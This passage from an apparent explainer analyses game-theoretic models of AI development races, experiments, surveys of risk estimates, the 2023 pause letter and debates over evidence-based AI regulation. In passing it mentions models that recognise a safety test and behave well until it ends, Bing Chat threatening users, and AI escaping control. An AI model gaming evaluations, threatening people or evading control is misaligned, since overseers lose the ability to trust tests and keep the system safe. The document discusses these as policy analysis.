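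Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord lets each lab choose its speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could still make the race safer. If every lab raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall, but only to 54 percent, because the labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. With the same safety research under a common rule, the probability would be about 4 percent.

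The model has one other route to the slower pace, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

The figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it cannot show that labs are racing because of the prize. The calibration fails when the probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because labs would then spend more than half of their computing on capability research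 even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that threshold. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, even labs under a common rule would see no reason to slow down.

A lab that slows here removes some of the hazard itself, so the danger still affects its decision, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* the danger cancels out. The larger the hazard, the more harm a month of delay prevents. A warning can therefore slow a racing lab, but it has to be far stronger than one that would slow labs deciding together.

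### Do people race in experiments?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a simple race. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

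The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

The experimenters had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found no difference. They added the 10 percent group later, and its players took somewhat more risk. Players facing 60 or 90 percent still chose Unsafe more than half the time, although both figures are far above the roughly 13 percent at which players start to do better if they all show restraint.

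The evidence on falling behind is weak, despite the paper's title. The experimenters looked for the effect only after their planned tests had failed, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The rival's last move was a better predictor. In both versions, a player who had just been safe had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just done so, though this effect narrowly missed significance in the preregistered analysis. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

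The experiment resembles the setting Choi and colleagues describe more than a race towards a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It also involved small sums and no executives. But it suggests that people in a race watch what their rival is doing and are not very sensitive to the size of the danger.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and 56 percent for the human players.

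Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position.

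It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. The results are therefore poor evidence of how a company would behave, or even of how these models would behave when advising one.

### The case for a race to the top

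Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that competition can also make AI safer, in a "race to the top". The argument does not require altruism. A lab that adopts a safety practice attracts researchers who worry about AI and businesses that want a supplier less likely to embarrass them. Journalists ask the other labs why they have not done the same, and those labs copy the practice. The first lab then no longer stands out, so it has a reason to look for the next improvement.

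In the running example, the firm with a rival gains 25 by releasing now. If waiting earned it a reputation worth 15 in later profit, its threshold would fall back from 12.5 to 5 percent. A reputation worth 21 would lower the threshold to society's 2 percent, and one worth 25 would make the firm wait however small the risk.

Some evidence supports this. Tsoy's travel agencies, described earlier, spend more on safety because they compete. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team on the safety of future AI, joined Anthropic after OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Labs have also copied one another. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. In the race experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe after their rival had chosen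 it.

But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and they can hardly see a lower chance of catastrophe. Publishing a policy also costs much less than delaying a product, so rivals that copied the policy might not copy a delay. Gan cites Amodei's own essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the objection that a lab that slows its research may lose its commercial lead. That objection would be weak if a good reputation reliably made up for the loss.

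Rewards for safety could still weaken the race without ending it. If these rewards halved the value of a head start in Gan's model, takeoff would last 29 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

A lab that hopes to lead by example also has to remain one of the leading developers. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be among them to influence the industry's safety standards. But its entry adds a competitor. In Gan's illustrative figures, a third lab raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. If its example led all three labs to increase their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing, the probability would fall to 54 percent. The new lab would have to bring about a fivefold increase in everyone's safety research to roughly offset its own entry,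 unless another company would have taken its place.

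## When would evidence of danger lead rivals to slow down together?

A firm loses less profit by slowing down if its rival notices and slows down too. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms that care only about profit find it hard to stop together. Their later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down as well as stop, and is easier to work through with numbers.

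### How much danger makes pacing pay

The hazard in this model depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities (the frontier) are ahead of safety work (the safety threshold). The threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities can rise when it races. Each firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's.

Suppose two firms start level, exactly at the threshold, with these invented figures:

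- Discount rate (r): 25 percent a year
- Profit growth from a firm's own progress at full speed (α): 30 percent a year
- Profit lost to a rival's progress at full speed (β): 10 percent a year
- Speed of safety progress (g): half of full speed
- Hazard (λ): the same at any distance above the threshold, and zero otherwise

If both firms pace, their profits grow by 10 percent a year and there is no danger. If both race, profits grow by 20 percent a year until a disaster ends them. In multiples of current annual profit, the two paths are worth:

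- Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.15 = 6.67
- Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ)

The last column of the table gives the equilibria, meaning the patterns of behaviour that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 10% | 6.67 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.88 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
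| 15% | 5 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

A firm that paces moves at half speed and gives up 15 percentage points of profit growth. If its rival also paces, it regains 5 points, so slowing down together costs each firm 10 points and is worthwhile when the hazard is above 10 percent. If the rival races, slowing down costs the full 15 points. It is then worthwhile only when the hazard is above 15 percent, and only for a firm that is ahead, because a firm that is behind cannot lower the frontier. In general, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) for slowing down together and (1 − g)α for slowing down alone.

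Below 10 percent, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. No threat can make them pace either, since a firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does. Between 10 and 15 percent, a warning makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. Slowing down is more profitable for the leader than racing if the rival then paces. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 times its initial annual profit by slowing down and 0.3448 times by racing, so it races.

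These cutoffs are high. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 39 percent, and the firms still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its future profits in a disaster, and a firm that took any account of harm to outsiders would pace at a lower hazard. Faster safety progress also lowers the cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If safety progressed at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 4 and 6 percent.

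A severe warning can also fail to slow a race because it comes late. For firms already above the threshold, a pause stops growth at once, but the danger continues until safety catches up. With the original figures and a hazard of 12 percent, two level firms would pause if safety needed less than about seven months to catch up, and would race on if it needed longer. At 20 percent, they would wait up to two years.

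### What happens when firms cannot see each other's progress

The cutoffs assume that each firm sees its rival's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider models that stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment, and that earn money and create danger only afterwards. A firm can then break an understanding and build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than this:

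| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10.5% | 8 months |
| 11% | 17 months |
| 12% | 3.2 years |
| 14% | 9.8 years |

At 15 percent or more, pacing can last whatever the lag. Joint racing also remains possible under this version's looser definition of equilibrium, because a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot lower the frontier by itself. Evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. The calculation leaves out the danger from models that a lab uses internally before deploying them to customers.

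*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that each advance at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes from each new step, not from technology that already exists. A firm stops when the hazard reaches the proportional gain in profit from one more step, which is 30 percent a year with the growth figures above. Each firm ignores the profit its progress takes from the other. If the two decided together, they would count that loss and stop at 20 percent. If the hazard doubled every year, competing firms would stop about seven months later than they would if they decided together.

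Neither firm goes further than that as long as each can see the other stop. A firm that stops at 30 percent knows that its rival will see this and will then want to stop too. But if the rival takes time to notice, the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. Let ω be the rate at which firms detect a stop, so that the average delay is 1/ω. Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if

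ω < rα/(λ − α + β)

This means an average delay of more than 2.7 years if the hazard is 40 percent a year, and more than 5.3 years if it is 60 percent. Firms facing a greater danger can therefore tolerate slower detection.

Fudenberg and Koh then add distrust. Each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Suppose each puts the chance of a rational rival at 60 percent, and the hazard is 40 percent a year:

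| Average time to notice a stop | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 3.1 years | Both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1.1 to 3.1 years | Both race forever |
| Less than 1.1 years | One may stop first and the other follow |

Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped makes matters worse at first. If two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. When proof takes years, waiting for it is too dangerous to be worthwhile. When proof comes sooner, waiting adds little danger, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before a firm will risk stopping first in the hope that its rival follows. With an average detection delay of six months, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 32 percent, and it falls to at most 11 percent as detection becomes immediate.

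A warning can also prolong a race if the danger remains after firms stop. Suppose another year of development would raise profit by 30 percent and add 10 percentage points to a lasting yearly hazard. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm compares its profit growth with the added hazard divided by r + λ. If the hazard is already 5 percent, that ratio is 33 percent (0.10/0.30), which exceeds the profit growth, so the firm stops. If a warning reveals that the hazard is 15 percent, the ratio falls to 25 percent (0.10/0.40), and the firm continues because it has a shorter expected future to protect. In the pacing model, a higher hazard encourages restraint because safety work can bring the danger back to zero. Whether a warning slows firms therefore depends partly on whether slowing down would make them safer.

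### The least worried firm sets the pace

These models also assume that both firms know the hazard. Suppose that in the pacing example one firm estimates it at 16 percent and the other at 5 percent. The less worried firm races, because it values joint racing at 10 and joint pacing at 6.67. The more worried firm cannot slow the frontier alone, so it races too. A warning that persuaded only the more worried firm would not have slowed either one.

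The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, which can arise even among people who all want the best for everyone. Suppose a technology is too dangerous to release, and each firm that studies it has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one firm releases it is 36 percent with two firms and 67 percent with five. The most optimistic firm decides the outcome, so adding firms makes a mistaken release more likely. If the firms share tests and data, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and the chance of release falls towards 20 percent.

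Disagreement and distrust also reinforce each other. To a worried rival, a firm whose leaders dismiss the danger looks the same as one that would keep racing whatever the evidence. So two firms may keep racing even though both believe a warning, because each doubts that the other does.

### Does it help to know more about rivals?

In the early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams could take fewer precautions once they knew one another's positions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that this depends on how much a small lead matters. Their players are two states. Each has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which it subtracts from its capability to give its performance, k. State i wins with probability

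e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning. When m is 6, it gives 65 percent, and at very high values any lead wins.

When each state knows the other's capability, a state that is far ahead can be careful, and one that is far behind may give up trying to catch up. States with similar capabilities cut safety to win. If any lead wins, the extreme case, and losing to the rival is half as good as winning, a leader whose capability is 0.5 above its rival's chooses full safety. A leader only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. A state that does not know its own capability is never more reckless on average than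 one that does.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Correcting the mistake did not end the build-up, and the United States had over 1,000 by 1965. The authors use the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to illustrate the opposite effect, in which information speeds up a race. The launch showed that the United States was close behind in the space race, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. Historical cases like these fit the model but cannot test it, because each has other explanations.

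Firms can also hide what their safety tests find. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2022), in *Negative results in science*, model two players who receive independent evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. When results are private, a player about to invest has to consider that its rival may have received bad news and quietly dropped out, so it looks for more evidence and invests later.

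Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and each firm's tests find half of all faults. After a clean test, a firm puts the chance that the project is sound at 67 percent. If its rival publishes a clean result too, the chance rises to 80 percent. If the rival keeps its results secret, the chance stays at 67 percent, and a firm that wants to be 75 percent sure has to keep testing.

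Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants to avoid bad investments may prefer secrecy, and that policy should weaken winner-takes-all competition before it regulates transparency. In a later version, *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti find that promoting disclosure uniformly may backfire when competition is severe, and that welfare is highest when firms differ most in how much they disclose.

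This argument for secrecy is weaker for AI dangers, because firms in these models are cautious to avoid bearing the loss from a bad project, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on others. Secrecy is also harmful when one firm has found a fault. In the example, publishing the result would stop the rival, but if the firm keeps it secret, the rival's own tests have a one-in-two chance of missing the fault.

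### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Those who think a joint pause is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes a post by Hunter Ash, who argues that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasons that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. Ash concludes that if a rival builds one in secret and it works, the other side has no chance to retaliate.

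The essay replies with a simple model. If nobody builds, everyone gets 0. If someone builds an AI that stays under control, the winner gains W and the loser loses as much. If the AI escapes control, both lose D. Let q be the probability of that. Building while the other side pauses is worth

(1 − q)W − qD

so a player prefers to join a pause when q is above W/(W + D). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is the 50 percent that Ash had in mind. If doom is 9 times as bad, the cutoff is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. Above the cutoff the game is a stag hunt.

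*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result for two countries. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. The gain from accelerating alone is then 20. If the expected loss from the added danger is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 20, they are in a coordination game.

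But a stag hunt can still end in a race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that the harm from losing does not affect which game the players are in. It does affect how much they must trust each other. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the essay's payoffs imply that a player will pause only if it puts the chance that the other side pauses at least this high:

| Probability of doom (q) | Losing as bad as winning is good | Losing three times as bad |
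|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% |

When a warning is just above the cutoff, rivals will pause only if they trust each other almost completely, and Ash's worry about secret building is a good reason to withhold that trust. A stronger warning helps by reducing the trust each side needs.

A more serious objection is that the players may not agree on q. The essay cites AI company leaders to show that they take the danger seriously, but their estimates of its probability may differ widely. Amodei and Elon Musk have given probabilities of 10 percent or more. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said only that the probability is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is "probably non-negligible". If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, someone who puts it at 20 percent would join a trusted pause, while someone who puts it at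 5 percent would build whatever the other side did. The first person would expect this and build too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way, and they list this among the limitations of their model.

People can also disagree about how much winning is worth. According to an essay in TIME, most of us may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a lot. One reader of the online essay added that fast progress could make the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. For someone who valued winning so highly that doom was only 3 times as bad, the cutoff would be 25 percent.

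States have a further reason for restraint, even if they don't believe AI could escape control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption most often used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a race for such a weapon would raise the risk of war between great powers because each state puts its own survival first, and they therefore call this a trust dilemma. Companies don't expect competitors to attack them for being ahead, so firms that disagree about the dangers of AI lack this reason to stop.

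The essay is right that a high enough danger can make a joint pause stable, but Ash's cutoff of 50 percent is too high for anyone who thinks the harm of doom would far exceed the benefit of winning. The pause is stable only if every important competitor estimates the danger to be above its own cutoff and expects the others to estimate it above theirs. Median estimates of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers are close to the cutoff in the essay's example, so even moderate disagreement could put competitors on opposite sides of it.

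## What makes a warning credible enough to act on?

A warning should change a firm's estimate of the danger only if the warning would be likelier in a world where the danger is real. Statisticians call the ratio between the two likelihoods the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses it to update an estimate:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it is not. At 2 percent they are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. In the running example, a firm without rivals waits at 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) and a firm with a rival waits at 12.5 percent (1 to 7). Starting from 2 percent, the evidence therefore has to be this many times likelier if the danger is real:

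- To reach 5 percent: (1/19) ÷ (1/49) = 49/19 ≈ 2.6
- To reach 12.5 percent: (1/7) ÷ (1/49) = 49/7 = 7

Suppose a test raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases where there is danger and in 20 percent of cases where there is none. Its likelihood ratio is 4, so an alarm raises the estimated probability of danger from 2 to 7.5 percent. At that estimate, the firm with a rival still releases, while the firm without rivals waits.

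The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence:

| Starting estimate | Ratio needed to reach 5% | Ratio needed to reach 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.5 | 28 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 7 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Since the least worried firm can set the pace for all of them, the top row is often the one that counts.

### Why ten experts can count as one

Suppose an expert is twice as likely to give a warning if the danger is real as if it is not. One warning then raises the estimated probability of danger from 2 to 3.9 percent. If ten such experts investigate separately and all give the warning, the odds of danger increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability rises to 95 percent. If all ten have only read the same test report, their warnings count as one and the probability rises only to 3.9 percent.

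Most groups of experts are somewhere in between. A standard approximation treats n experts as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

| Correlation | Ten experts are worth | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.9% |

If the signatories' evidence overlaps even a little, a long list of signatures loses most of its value as evidence. A second expert who reads the same report can still catch a mistake the first one made, so a second opinion is worth asking for, but that doesn't justify asking for a thousand.

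### Tests, motives and something to do with the time

A source that warns about everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, and nobody learns anything from it. Credibility depends on how often a source stays quiet when there is no danger, as well as on how often it notices one. Here are three imaginary tests, again starting from 2 percent:

| Alarm if dangerous | Alarm if safe | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after a clean result |
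|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 15.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 30% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.3% | 1.1% |

The third row shows roughly how the first test would perform if models often recognised it and behaved well until it was over. An alarm would still be some evidence of danger, but a clean result would be much less reassuring.

Repeating a test helps if the second run could fail for different reasons from the first. Alarms from the second test at two laboratories would raise the estimate to 15.5 percent if the laboratories' errors were independent, but would leave it near 5.8 percent if both used the same flawed questions.

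A record of safe operation is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39 percent chance of nine successes in a row.

The source's motives also affect the ratio. People who lose money or a career by warning have little reason to do it unless they believe what they say, whereas someone who profits from alarm might raise it anyway. But sincere people can be mistaken, so a speaker's personal loss mainly rules out the possibility that they made the warning up.

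A firm that fully believes a warning still gains little by delaying deployment if testers are unlikely to find the fault in the meantime. A warning that specifies a test to run or a defence to build is therefore more likely to delay deployment than an equally believable one that does not.

### What AI researchers think of the risk

The research group AI Impacts ran the most cited survey in 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, about one in seven. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean.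 Another question assumed that AI would come to outperform people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents to that question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the point of view of people who already feared extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that respondents answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and that the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. The similar medians show that the exact wording made little difference.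 They don't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions raised the subject of extinction, and they can't show what the six in seven people who did not take part would have said.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and the analysis covers 4,260 replies. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was left open to avoid suggesting any answer. Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Asked about the overall balance, 87 percent thought that AI's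 benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3 percent figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, but it does not contradict the earlier survey. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Their survey also predates most of the evidence that now worries people. It came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering (Tech Brew, 2025).

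More recently, opinion seems to have moved towards caution. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, people with quite different estimates of the danger can share that preference.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the risk from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy), with Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent. To move from LeCun's figure to 12.5 percent, a person would need evidence more than 1,400 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google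 DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard University about existential risk, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, on nearly the same question that got 5 percent from researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so they may underestimate the danger. But people may also study those ideas because they are already worried, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

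Low estimates of AI risk sometimes depend on the assumption that people will act on warnings. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts thought a deadly global catastrophe was about five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. They disagreed about whether the death toll would reach a tenth of the world's population, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A company that cited such a forecast as a reason not to slow down would be relying on others to slow it down later.

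None of these numbers measures the risk of releasing one particular model, because the survey question covers all future AI. If a 5 percent risk were spread evenly over 50 major releases, each would carry about 0.1 percent, far below either firm's threshold. A manager could therefore accept the researchers' median and still release all 50 models. A test result about a particular model is much harder to set aside this way.

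People can also accept an estimate of risk without acting on it. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61 percent put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI textbook author Stuart Russell,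 Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not promise to wait for anyone. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. In December Google presented Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, now argues for slowing down but maintains that the idea "made little sense" in 2023, because developers had no good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models misbehave in ways researchers can investigate, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the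 risk. In the terms used above, Amodei thinks the chance of finding the fault was close to zero in 2023 but no longer is.

The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check, and they wanted policymakers to set up regulators and liability rules. Little of that work requires a model that can deceive people. Another use of the time would have been to investigate why Microsoft's Bing Chat had threatened some of its users in February 2023. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong.

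Amodei is probably right that six months would have taught researchers little about controlling today's systems. His argument is weaker against the signatories' other aim of preparing institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that Congress can take several years to act and worries that recent policy is at least a year behind the technology. That is a reason to have started earlier, but governments could have done so without a pause, and most of them could not have finished in six months.

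In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, who know the systems well. Yet the request would place little burden on their employers unless someone used the tools.

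### Acting too early or too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which society risks either entrenching measures that don't work or leaving itself exposed. The dilemma arises because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. How much evidence is needed depends heavily on the standard chosen. In the running example, where a disaster costs 1,000, society should wait once the probability of disaster is above 2 percent. A government that started from that estimate but insisted on being 95 percent sure of the danger would need evidence 931 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't (19 × 49).

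If society waits whenever the risk of disaster is 4 percent, about 24 out of 25 delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. The policy will still have been right if each delay does far less harm than the disaster it might prevent, so a history of false alarms doesn't prove that people were foolish to act on them. Critics of early regulation doubt that the harm from delay would be that small.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding more evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as it was for the tobacco industry. The companies that would face regulation fund or carry out much of the research, and decide which of their own findings to publish. They also have a reason not to write dangers down, since those records may later be used against them in a lawsuit. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and the worst ones have no precedent. If governments act only on existing evidence,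 they will tend to neglect harms that companies have not disclosed or that researchers cannot easily study.

In their remedy, Casper and colleagues distinguish two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. The paper accepts that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But Casper and colleagues think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence and cost little. Suppose a disaster would cost society 1,000, and an incident-reporting rule would cost 1 and reduce the chance of disaster by a tenth. The rule would be worth having if the probability of disaster were above 1 percent, so at 2 percent there would be no reason to wait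 for more evidence.

The other side worries that weak evidence leads to bad rules. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of the probability of an AGI catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks.

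These positions are closer than they sound. The academics Casper and colleagues criticise most sharply ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and they also call for incident reporting and a registry. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York for much the same reason Casper and colleagues give. The remaining dispute is over when to impose binding limits. Amodei thinks the time has come, now that Claude Mythos has demonstrated the danger to cybersecurity. He proposes compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release.

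Someone who sincerely wants better evidence should support rules that would produce it and say in advance what result would be enough to act on. A company that opposes incident reporting because nobody has shown that incidents are common is probably asking for evidence in order to delay.

### Are developers' warnings a form of marketing?

When an AI company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, the claim of power may impress customers and investors. The company may also hope for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, or for a slowdown that preserves the current ranking of companies. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the 2026 appeals for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

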